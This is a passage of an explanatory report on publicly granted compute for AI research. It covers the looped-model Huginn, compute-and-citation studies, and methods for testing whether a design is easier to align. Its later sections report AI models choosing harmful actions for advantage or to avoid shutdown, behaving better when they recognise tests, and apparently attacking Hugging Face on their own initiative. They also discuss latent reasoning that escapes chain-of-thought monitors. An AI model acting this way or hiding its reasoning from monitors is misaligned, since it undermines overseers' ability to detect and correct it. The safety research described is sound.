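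Prima Mente, a start-up working on dementia, had the largest project, with a million GPU-hours. According to the University of Bristol, it trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens. By the formula for training compute, that would take 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 30 times what a million GPU-hours can supply. Both claims could be true if the model uses only a few billion of its parameters for each token. Otherwise, the training must have been much smaller than the description suggests.

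Two of the ten projects in the university's account concern AI safety and security. Both test how training data affects a model's behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took part in both. None of the ten tests a new general-purpose architecture. As with NSF's examples, the university chose projects that would interest the public, so architecture research is probably more common than it is in this account. Still, the centre's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, says in the podcast that health is the largest area of use.

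An application's chance of success is hard to estimate. The University of Bristol reports that every call has had more demand than it could meet but gives no success rates. Some calls seem to have been heavily oversubscribed. Olson reports that applicants for some projects asked for ten times the available time. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the Sovereign AI fund received over 200 applications in its first three months, for a total of more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need 17 months to supply that much, even if it served nobody else.

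The consultancy London Economics, however, found in an evaluation for the government that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand during the period it studied, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). That period covered the set-up and early operation of the machines, when 43 universities had 414 projects between them, so demand may have caught up since. London Economics also warned that capacity was starting to limit use as the Sovereign AI fund gave out more time on the machines. Academics who want to test new designs are increasingly competing with start-ups for the same chips.

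Estimates of national demand are much less reliable. Salmon also reports Technopolis's estimate that the UK currently needs 33 to 40 billion H100 GPU-hours a year and that national facilities meet about 15% of this. But 15% would be at least 5 billion GPU-hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can produce. One of the two figures must be badly wrong or measure something else, so they are little help in deciding how much larger AIRR should be.

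### Chips without salaries

Neither Gateway nor the open access call provides any money. An award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would cost about $4.2 million at the assumed price, but the group still has to find salaries for the people who write the code and monitor the training runs. Olson cites a May 2026 survey in which 87% of users said they couldn't have done their work without free access. That shows how much computing power matters to people who already have salaries, but the survey didn't include people who couldn't apply because they had no salary.

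The calls also restrict who can lead a project. In the open access call, academic project leaders must be lecturers or equivalent, which excludes doctoral students and most junior researchers. Gateway is more flexible and also accepts research software engineers. But its project leaders must have a contract with an eligible organisation, while the open access call also accepts a substantial relationship with one. A safety researcher who works alone would need to find a host organisation for either.

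Organisations outside academia face a further condition when their work counts as a feasibility study, industrial research or experimental development. For the first two, the value of the compute can make up at most 70% of a small organisation's project costs. A small safety laboratory with 50,000 GPU-hours, worth $150,000 at the assumed price, would have to cover at least $64,000 of other costs. With the largest award it would have to cover $1.8 million. A small nonprofit may therefore have to raise a lot of money before it can accept free compute. The rule comes from subsidy law and stops the government from paying for most of a company's product development.

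UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* describes research fellowships that provide both salaries and dedicated time on AIRR. Fellows first get 10,000 GPU-hours through Gateway to learn the system and fix technical problems. The existing scheme is for work that combines AI with other disciplines, but a similar fellowship for people testing new architectures would mean they no longer had to apply to separate reviewers for salaries and computing time.

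### European routes

The European Union shares supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which it runs with its member states and partner countries. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. Others are older. Leonardo in Italy, for example, uses A100s, so a GPU-hour there provides roughly a third as much computation as one on JUPITER.

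In 2025 EuroHPC introduced three AI routes for companies, aimed mainly at start-ups and small firms. Playground offered up to 5,000 GPU-hours, Fast Lane up to 50,000, and Large Scale more. Applicants had to be based in the EU or in a country that takes part in the relevant EU programmes. University researchers had a separate route, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. None of these routes was specifically for basic AI research, so an academic group with a new architecture had to present it as AI for science or join an EU-funded project. A start-up could apply for a large award by presenting the same architecture as a future product.

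## New architectures trained on granted compute

At least one government has paid for a large test of a new architecture. In late 2024, researchers from the University of Maryland, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and research institutes in Tübingen trained a language model called Huginn on Frontier, the US Energy Department's supercomputer in Tennessee. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) describes the model. The researchers published their failed attempts along with the final model, so outsiders can see what one large award of computing time can produce.

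### A model that can compute for longer

An ordinary transformer passes every token through a fixed stack of layers, so it does as much computation for an obvious next word as for the answer to a hard arithmetic problem. Companies get around this by training models to write out their reasoning, so that the models do more computation by producing more text. Huginn can do more computation without producing extra text.

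It has only eight layers, in three groups:

1. The first two layers, called the prelude, turn the text into an internal representation.
2. The next four, the core, start from random numbers and use the prelude's output to refine them. The core then runs again on its own result, as often as the user wants.
3. The last two layers, the coda, turn the final result into a prediction of the next token.

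With 32 passes through the core, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The core receives the prelude's output on every pass. Without this input, the result would depend too much on the starting point.

During training, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32, so the model learned to make predictions after few passes or many. To save memory, the training program worked backwards through only the last eight passes. Huginn reasons in latent space, like the models the start-up Pathway is developing. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the concern that this makes a model harder to oversee.

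### The award

The computing time came from INCITE, an Energy Department programme, separate from NAIRR, for very large projects. Geiping and colleagues thank INCITE without naming a project, but two of them, Abhinav Bhatele and Tom Goldstein, led one whose 2024 award appears to match. It was one of 75 awards that year, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Wins DOE Award to Advance AI Using Supercomputers*, and included 600,000 node-hours on Frontier, or 4.8 million GPU-hours at eight GPUs per node.

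The project's official summary, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Democratizing AI by Training Deployable Open-source Language Models*, lists three aims: to explore efficient alternatives to the transformer, to improve software for training on many GPUs, and to adapt the trained models to particular tasks. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* presents new architectures as the whole purpose of the award. Goldstein told the university that the team wanted models that needed less memory, which small academic laboratories could use. Safety was not a stated reason for wanting new architectures.

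### Two failed attempts

The group first trained small models on up to 10 billion tokens. At that size, the choice of normalisation method, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, made little difference.

At full size, it mattered a great deal. The first attempt soon stopped improving because each pass through the core made the representations of different tokens more alike, until the model represented every token in a text the same way.

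For the second attempt, the group changed the normalisation, the scale of the token representations and the way the core combined its previous result with the text. The model recovered from an early collapse and its loss began to fall, but its predictions were no better after 32 passes than after one. It had learned to ignore the result of the previous pass, so it worked as a shallow transformer and the extra passes were wasted.

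The third attempt restored the original order of normalisation layers, kept the new way of combining inputs and used a lower learning rate. It trained for another 750 billion tokens without serious trouble. If the award had covered only one run, the project would have ended with the first failure.

On Frontier, connections between nodes kept freezing when the group used more than 128 to 256 nodes, and the run needed 512. After much trial and error, the group wrote its own communication code, which sent data in packages of exactly 64 megabytes, though few groups have people who can write such code.

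### The main run

Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, and the group trained it on 795 billion tokens with 4,096 GPUs. Training ran in 21 segments of up to 12 hours each, mostly in early December 2024. At the reported speed of 1 to 1.2 million tokens a second, it took between 750,000 and 900,000 GPU-hours. If every segment had lasted the full 12 hours, the total would be just over a million.

Frontier's AMD chips are much slower than H100s. The run used 1.2 to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, depending on the estimation method, or roughly 100,000 H100 GPU-hours. It would have taken almost ten years on a typical academic's four A100s.

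The main run used at most about a fifth of the Frontier award. The rest had to cover failed attempts, a comparison model and the project's other aims. Geiping and colleagues write that they had enough compute for either several tiny models or one medium-sized model, and they chose the medium-sized one because tiny models would not show how the design scales.

That choice left the group with no compute to test different mixtures of training data, so it guessed, using a lot of code and mathematics and what it hoped was enough ordinary text. It also kept the learning rate constant, which let it add another segment of training whenever Frontier had room. Developers normally lower the learning rate at the end of training because this improves the model. The group later imitated the effect by averaging 75 versions of the model from late in training. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics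 problems, rose from 35% to 39%, although the averaged model also used 64 passes instead of 32.

### What the comparison with its twin leaves open

The group also trained a twin of Huginn that goes through the core only once. The twin was trained on 180 billion tokens, so a fair comparison is with an early version of Huginn that had been trained on a similar amount of text. The table also includes the final Huginn and two ordinary transformers from the Allen Institute for AI.

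| Model | Training tokens | Training FLOP | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin, one pass | 0.18 trillion | 3 × 10²¹ | 2% | 24% |
| Huginn, early version | 0.18 trillion | 2.8 × 10²² | 9% | 26% |
| Huginn, final version | 0.8 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 35% | 31% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6% | 28% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 62% | 61% |

Huginn outperforms its twin by a large margin in mathematics and by a smaller one on questions that mostly test recall. The repeated passes clearly matter, because the final model solves none of the GSM8K problems when it makes only one pass.

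But the twin had far less compute. The usual factor of 6 operations per parameter doesn't apply to Huginn, because the training program works backwards through only some of the passes. McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, give a formula for this case:

Training compute ≈ (6 × N₁ + 2 × N₂) × training tokens

N₁ is the number of parameters in the parts that the program runs both forwards and backwards, and N₂ is the number in the parts it runs only forwards. Both include a parameter once for each pass that uses it. Huginn has 1.5 billion parameters in its core and another 1.5 billion in its prelude and coda together. The prelude, the coda and eight passes through the core run in both directions, so N₁ is 1.5 + 8 × 1.5 = 13.5 billion. The other 24 passes run only forwards, so N₂ is 24 × 1.5 = 36 billion. Huginn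 needs 6 × 13.5 + 2 × 36 = 153 billion FLOP per token, and the twin needs 6 × 3 = 18 billion.

Huginn had 8.5 times as much compute as its twin. With equal compute, the twin could have trained on 1.5 trillion tokens or had about 25 billion parameters, and either version might have beaten the early Huginn. The experiment shows that Huginn uses its extra passes well, but it can't show that looping is a better use of compute than adding layers or training text.

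The OLMo models are closer to Huginn in compute but differ in almost everything else. Huginn far outscored OLMo-7B in mathematics, perhaps because so much of Huginn's training text was mathematical. OLMo-2 far outscored Huginn with only slightly more compute. Geiping and colleagues plausibly attribute this gap to larger and more carefully chosen datasets, but a company looking at these scores in early 2025 would have had little reason to switch to Huginn's architecture.

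On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Huginn's score rose from 38% to 49% when it was given a relevant fact, while OLMo-2's rose from 46% to 53%. Huginn seems to store fewer facts than a larger model but makes good use of the ones it is given.

### Cheaper tests that came later

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, by Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), supplied the comparison that Huginn lacked. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight passes through the core. Models with more passes had fewer layers in the core, so that all models of the same width did nearly the same computation per token. The results fit a formula for the size of the ordinary transformer that a looped model can match:

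Effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_core

Here r is the number of passes, N_core is the number of parameters in the core and N_once is the number outside it. If φ were 1, four passes through one block would be as good as four separate blocks, and if it were 0, the extra passes would add nothing. Schwethelm and colleagues estimated φ at 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Four passes are therefore as good as about 4^0.46 = 1.9 separate blocks but take as much computation as four. In their example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but training it takes as much computation as training an ordinary one with a billion.

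This result counts against looping as a way to lower the loss, and it held up in a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest earlier runs. It doesn't settle the question for Huginn, which makes 32 passes and was meant for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on mathematics problems and simple reasoning tasks, probably because models this small do badly at both. The figure of 0.46 rose to 0.65 when they used a richer connection between passes, and fell to 0.38 when the training program worked backwards through only half the passes, a milder version of Huginn's shortcut.

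The 116 runs took at most 1,800 H100 GPU-hours, less than 2% of the compute used for Huginn's main run. Schwethelm and colleagues also used public machines, at a Bavarian computing centre and on a EuroHPC supercomputer in Spain. A programme that had granted compute to this study first would have known much better what a large run needed to test, namely whether looping improves reasoning enough to make up for its higher loss.

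McLeish and colleagues, many of whom had worked on Huginn, found some evidence that it does. They took ordinary models with about a billion parameters, removed a few layers, turned some of the remaining layers into a loop and continued training on 50 billion tokens of mathematics. For the same additional training compute, the looped versions scored higher on mathematics problems than the originals. Even with 32 passes through the loop, one of these runs takes no more than about 1,300 H100 GPU-hours, so a 10,000 GPU-hour award covers several. In another experiment with a broader mix of text, a looped model with 700 million parameters scored 51% on GSM8K, against 45% for the original, and did about equally well on general questions. It also beat the published scores of Huginn, which is five times its size.

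This is better evidence than the comparison with the twin because the compute is equal, but it addresses the narrower question of whether to add a loop to a finished transformer. The ordinary models' scores had levelled off by the end of training, and nobody has yet repeated the comparison on a much larger model.

Other follow-up work has made the design easier to train. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) trace a common kind of instability to the step that carries the result of one pass into the next. If that step enlarges the signal by 10% each time, 32 passes enlarge it 21-fold. Their version can only shrink the part of the signal carried over. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while Huginn's arrangement trained successfully only at the two lowest. This problem differs from the collapse in Huginn's first attempt, but it shows up in models with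 140 million parameters, so small tests can catch some of these failures once researchers know what to measure.

The company ByteDance has since led work on Ouro, a set of looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as were used for Huginn (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). The larger Ouro model has 2.6 billion parameters and matches ordinary models with 8 billion on most benchmarks. This saves memory but not compute, because the model passes through all its layers four times and so needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues also found that looping doesn't help a model store more facts but does help it combine them, which fits Huginn's results on OpenBookQA.

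Looping may be more attractive when training text is scarce. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compares small models trained on little text. A looped model scored 76% on a grammar test, compared with 71% for an ordinary model that needed the same computation to run. The deeper ordinary models had a lower training loss but worse grammar, which suggests that they had memorised more of the text.

Researchers have also kept using Huginn itself, because the group released the model's weights, code and data. *Retrofitting Recurrent Vision-Language Models from Pretrained Backbones* (2026) mentions a model that combines Huginn with an image encoder, and *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses Huginn to test ways of generating text faster. Neither project had to repeat Huginn's 100,000 GPU-hours of training.

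### Who supplied the compute for other models

Huginn is unusual among models trained on granted compute. Most of the best-known ones are transformers, and the largest training runs were for projects that mainly aimed to produce an open model.

BLOOM is an early example of a large language model trained on granted compute. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. It has 176 billion parameters, and training it took about 1.08 million A100 GPU-hours. BigScience compared several designs before the main run, but all of them were transformers.

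The Swiss model Apertus is the largest case. According to *Apertus* (2025), training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours on Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer. Its developers wanted an open, multilingual model that complies with rules on data. It too is a transformer, although they changed some components. Alps, like Frontier, needed a lot of work first. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes slow storage and an unstable network, and calls the run the first of its size in academia.

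Apertus also suggests how much compute an award must cover besides the final run. For the next version, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) records about 2 million GPU-hours of main training, out of 9 million allocated over the whole project. The 2 million figure excludes trial runs, evaluation, later training stages and idle time. A programme supporting a final run of 100,000 GPU-hours should probably expect to grant several times that.

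Companies have also given compute away. Google's TPU Research Cloud lends researchers its AI chips for free. Members of EleutherAI, then a volunteer group, used it in 2021 to train GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters. RWKV, a recurrent network started by an independent developer, Bo Peng, reached 14 billion parameters with compute from the start-up Stability AI. The xLSTM comes from a university group in Linz, Austria, that has had time on European public machines but is also backed by a company, NXAI.

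These projects used very different chips, so the table converts their training compute into H100 GPU-hours.

| Model | Design | Supplier | H100 GPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Recurrent-depth transformer | US government | 100,000 | Far ahead of its twin in mathematics, with 8.5 times the compute |
| BLOOM | Transformer | French government | 280,000 | Open model covering 46 human languages |
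| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Transformer | Swiss government | 4.8 million | Open multilingual model |
| GPT-J | Transformer | Google | 10,000 | One of the largest open language models of its time |
| RWKV, 14 billion parameters | Recurrent network | Stability AI | 20,000 | Similar to transformers of the same size on many benchmarks |
| xLSTM, largest run in the scaling study | Recurrent network | NXAI and public machines | 59,000 | Lower loss than transformers over most of the range tested |

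Huginn received about 2% of the compute that governments gave to the first three models. These are well-known cases and not a random sample, and groups whose new architecture failed are less likely to have announced it. Still, other large awards follow the same pattern. *INCITE 2023 Award*, an online announcement, reports that EleutherAI and its partners received 5.94 million hours on Summit's older V100 chips for work on large transformers. According to Argonne National Laboratory, INCITE gave AuroraGPT, a large model for science, 770,000 node-hours on the Aurora supercomputer in 2025. Six projects at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also won time from NAIRR or INCITE to train models for science.

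There are good reasons to choose transformers. A government that wants a model in its national languages has no reason to risk an unproven network, and a team with enough compute for only one large run will sensibly choose a design known to work. Open transformers are also useful to safety researchers, who need models whose internals they can examine. But money isn't the obstacle to testing more designs. The runs for Huginn, RWKV and xLSTM together took about 180,000 H100 GPU-hours, and Apertus took 27 times as many.

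### Does more compute lead to more influential research?

A single case like Huginn can't show whether compute awards usually pay off. Two studies have looked for a link across thousands of papers.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Papers that used more computing power tended to be cited more. Total processing speed correlated more strongly with citations than the number of GPUs did. Access to more GPUs was also associated with a higher chance of acceptance.

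The data are poor, though. Only about 17% of papers gave the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 authors and could compare published and private figures for 140 papers. In 46% of those, the authors had used more GPUs than the published figure. Some of the extra GPUs were used for unpublished experiments. If groups with more compute also run more unreported experiments, published figures understate how much compute an influential paper takes.

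*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three conferences on language processing, of which 5,360 gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 with usable figures, the fifth with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84–90% of the reported computing power each year but only 27–32% of the citations. About 14.5% of the papers in that fifth were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the rest.

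Among papers of the same year, conference and topic, ten times as much computing power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentage points in citation rank, for example from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. Adding computing power to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rank. This is discouraging for a programme that hopes to move academics from four GPUs to forty.

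It may also be misleading, because it measures compute by the peak speed of the largest set of chips that a paper mentions. Eight GPUs count the same whether a group used them for an afternoon or a year, while most awards grant a set number of hours of use. Most of the papers are also on topics where a large machine helps little, so the average effect across all of them could be tiny even if compute is decisive for the few groups that test new architectures.

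A more basic objection to both studies is that strong groups attract compute and would have written influential papers with less of it. Suppose strong groups publish four good papers a year and other groups publish two, whether or not they receive an award. If 80% of successful applicants are strong groups but only 40% of unsuccessful ones are, the successful applicants will average 3.6 papers and the unsuccessful ones 2.8. An evaluator who compared the two averages would wrongly conclude that awards raise output by 29%.

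Hao and colleagues acknowledge that an institution's wealth, reputation and contacts probably explain part of the link they found. Chen, Bao and colleagues adjusted for some such differences in further tests, but institution and team size don't measure how good a group's ideas are. The real effect of compute could therefore be smaller than either study suggests. It could also be larger for some groups, if those with the most to gain never get any.

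Public programmes are also highly selective. INCITE chose 75 projects in 2024, NAIRR's reviewers look for experience at a similar scale, and Bhatele's group already had its own software for training on thousands of GPUs. These researchers would surely have published good work in 2025 without Frontier. However skilled they were, though, they could not have trained Huginn without it, because a run that took a few weeks on Frontier would have taken ten years on four A100s. Very large runs are impossible without access to such a machine, so selection explains only who gets to do them.

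For smaller awards, a better test would compare winners with equally good applicants who missed out. No published study appears to have done this for computing time. The UK is well placed to try because AIRR's open access and Gateway calls use partial lotteries, and only chance separates the winners of such a lottery from the losers. If UKRI followed both groups for a few years, it could measure what the compute added, including whether the losers found computing power elsewhere.

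## Testing whether a design is easier to align

The architecture comparisons described so far measured how efficiently a design learns or how well it solves problems, but not how easily developers can make it pursue what they intend or check that it does. A programme meant to find safer designs needs a test for this, and very few exist.

### What a fair test would need

A group testing whether a looped model such as Huginn is easier to align than an ordinary transformer should train both on the same text, because training text alone can change how a model behaves. It should also compare them at equal capability. A weak model may look safe only because it can't carry out a deception, or unsafe only because it misunderstands the question.

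These two conditions can conflict. If the looped model learns faster, it will be more capable than the other model after training on the same text. The group can therefore save copies of both models during training, then compare copies trained on equal amounts of text and, separately, copies with equal scores on ordinary benchmarks.

The group then has to apply the same measures to both models. At least three matter:

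- **Behaviour:** how often the model chooses a harmful action when that action would help it reach a goal.
- **Interpretability:** how well researchers can tell why the model acted as it did, from its written reasoning or from the numbers inside it.
- **Response to correction:** how much further training it takes to remove a bad habit, and whether the habit comes back.

A single score for alignment would hide cases where a model gets better on one measure and worse on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in other tests, Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning had.

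Finally, the group should repeat the comparison at two or more model sizes. Some dangerous behaviour requires abilities that small models lack, and the design that is safer at one billion parameters may not be safer at a hundred billion.

### Why such tests are rare

Every training run produces a loss, so comparing the efficiency of two designs takes little work beyond the training itself. Alignment has no equally simple measure. To compare it, researchers first have to train each pretrained model to follow instructions, then write thousands of test questions and decide what counts as a bad answer.

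Many experimental models are also too weak to test. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) studied whether looped models reveal the real reasons for their answers. They tried Huginn, but it rarely used the hints in the test questions and didn't reliably follow instructions, so they based their main results on other models. Huginn's training run was large enough to study its mathematics, but not this aspect of its safety.

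The researchers also could not find a looped model and an ordinary one that differed only in architecture, so they had to compare models from different companies, trained on different data.

More capable models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. If one of two designs is better at spotting tests, it may look safer than it is.

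### A matched experiment on Isambard-AI

The closest thing to such a test on public compute varied the training text and kept the architecture fixed. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model trained on many accounts of dangerous AI will behave like a dangerous AI when told that it is an AI. Geodesic Research, a new laboratory for compute-intensive safety research, ran the study on Isambard-AI.

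The group trained transformers with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens that included longer and better texts. It made four versions:

- The **baseline** used ordinary text, including the usual amount of writing about AI.
- For the **filtered** version, a program removed most writing about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which came to 9% of the web text. Other text from the same collection took its place.
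- For the **bad-examples** version, the group added invented documents in which AI systems choose harmful actions. They made up about 1% of the training text.
- For the **good-examples** version, it added a similar amount of invented text in which AI systems choose the safe action.

Other AI models wrote the invented documents, nearly 15 million in all, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

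The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The harmful option always offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The group put every question in eight formats and switched the order of the answers, so that a preference for the first option wouldn't distort the results.

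The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the group wrote no documents about them so that it could check whether the models had learned anything more general. The table shows the share of harmful choices before any later training.

| Version | Questions covered by the documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
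| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing writing about AI. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on the held-back questions, so the best evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse is that the filtered version improved.

All four versions then received the same further training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the good-examples version did so 9% of the time. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

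However, the bad-examples version now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Testing only the pretrained models would have made the baseline look safer. Tests of an architecture could mislead researchers in the same way, so they need to measure its response to correction separately.

The good examples also worked when the group added them only at the end. One variant trained on a final billion tokens, half of them from invented documents. After later training, it made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the version with good examples throughout. By the formula for training compute, the final billion tokens takes about 30 GPU-hours, so almost any university group could repeat this step on an existing model. The University of Bristol says that 0.1% positive text was enough for a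 strong effect, a figure that fits these late additions but not the main experiment.

### How far to trust the result

Tice and colleagues tested their models on choices between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world. They say the models were too weak for realistic tests with tools and long tasks. The models' later training also left out reinforcement learning, which leading companies use heavily and which might weaken the effect further. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, reports "modestly positive results" from attempts to make the effect withstand later training that accidentally favours bad behaviour, but he doesn't consider the method ready for production.

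The group had the resources for only one training run per version, and its margins of error cover only the wording of the questions, not differences between training runs. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall from 45% to 9%, but could explain the rise from 45% to 51%. The results on the held-back questions are reassuring, although the same AI model wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The good examples also slightly lowered average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

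The University of Bristol says that OpenAI used Geodesic's invented documents in its experiments. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* confirms that OpenAI ran both sets of questions that Tice and colleagues had released and trained models on documents about aligned and misaligned AI, but it does not confirm that the documents were Geodesic's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the make-up of the pretraining data among the improvements behind Astra's better alignment, but does not mention Geodesic.

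The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used Isambard-AI for a related study of how malicious text in pretraining data can create hidden weaknesses in a model.

### Using the same method for architectures

All four of Geodesic's versions have the same architecture, so the experiment can't show whether any design is easier to align than the transformer, or even whether architecture matters for alignment. But it does show why two designs need identical training text to be compared fairly. Changing about 1% of the text moved the score by 36 percentage points, which could easily hide an effect of architecture.

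It also shows that a matched comparison is feasible with public computing power. Each full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, the equivalent of two Gateway awards. Tice and colleagues released their models, data and questions, so another group could train a hybrid or recurrent model of the same size on the same text as the baseline and test it with the same questions.

One run of each design probably wouldn't be enough. Suppose that scores from repeated runs of the same design have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an invented figure. Two equally safe designs, with one run each, would then differ by 10 points or more about one time in six. With four runs of each, their average scores would differ that much about one time in 200. Those eight runs would take 160,000 GPU-hours, well within the 1.4 million that AIRR's 2026 open access call offered.

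Tests could start with looped models, which would need the least compute. Most new architectures need pretraining from scratch, but McLeish and colleagues added loops to pretrained transformers using at most about 1,300 GPU-hours per run. Researchers could repeat their matched comparison and measure the models' behaviour as well as their performance in mathematics.

### Shared access to the inside of models

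To compare how interpretable two designs are, researchers need to see the numbers inside each model as it runs, because multiple-choice answers show only its behaviour. Large models need more GPUs than most academics have. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), one of the projects that NAIRR supports, gives them shared access.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for researchers to run experiments on models hosted elsewhere. A researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer using free software called NNsight. The experiment might replace layer 20's output for one sentence with its output for another, to see how the model's answer changes. NNsight sends the instructions to NDIF, which runs them on a model already loaded on its own GPUs and returns the results. Many researchers can share one copy of the model. *eDIF* (2025) describes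 a European counterpart.

NDIF doesn't train models, so it can't supply a matched pair of designs. But if one group trained such a pair and NDIF hosted both, dozens of other groups could examine them with the same methods. Training would account for most of the cost, and only one group would have to do it.

### How a new design could make oversight harder

The search for new architectures could also lead to models that are harder to oversee. Today's leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and developers use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that this works much better than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

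Reading a model's chain of thought also helps after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*).

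Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the method works and why it might stop working. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Their argument has four steps:

1. The most serious harms, such as sabotage that nobody notices, probably require long planning. A model that plans needs somewhere to keep its intermediate results.
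2. Within a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token.
3. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text.
4. Models learn language from human writing, so people can usually understand that text.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that a model could write harmless text while doing the incriminating reasoning internally. They also acknowledge that heavy reinforcement learning may pull the text away from ordinary language.

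A looped model doesn't fit the second step, because it feeds the output of later layers back into earlier ones without writing any text. Korbak and colleagues give Huginn as an example of latent reasoning and warn that such models might not need to put any of their reasoning into words. Geiping and colleagues had presented the same property as an advantage, since some kinds of reasoning are hard to express in words. Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh the loss of readable reasoning before adopting such an architecture, and to document their decision if they release the model, but they don't call for a ban.

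### Measuring how much reasoning can stay hidden

Researchers can estimate part of this risk without training a model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts the steps in the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because the additions can be done in pairs.

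Leaving out constant factors, the depth is:

Transformer: L × (log T + log D)

Recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

Transformer with hidden thoughts: N × L × (log T + log D)

L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of values that represent each token inside the model. N is the number of times the model feeds its internal result back into itself as a "thought" instead of writing a word. The table assumes L = 50, T = 100,000 and D = 4,096.

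| Design | Approximate hidden depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,400 |
| Text diffusion, if its rough drafts count as readable | 1,400 |
| Transformer that goes through all its layers four times | 5,700 |
| Transformer with 1,000 hidden thoughts | 1.4 million |
| Recurrent network that must work strictly step by step | 1.2 million |

Some recurrent designs don't belong in the last row. Mamba's update is simple enough for a computer to combine many steps in pairs, as with the eight numbers, so its depth should be much closer to a transformer's. The measure shows only how much hidden reasoning a design allows, not how much a trained model does. Someone also has to decide what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a diffusion model's drafts may be readable without explaining how it reached its answer.

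Even so, the group's software estimates the measure from a model's code in seconds, and its results were within about 30% of careful calculations by hand. Other researchers could use it to compare designs before using any GPU-hours for training.

### Reading the numbers instead of the words

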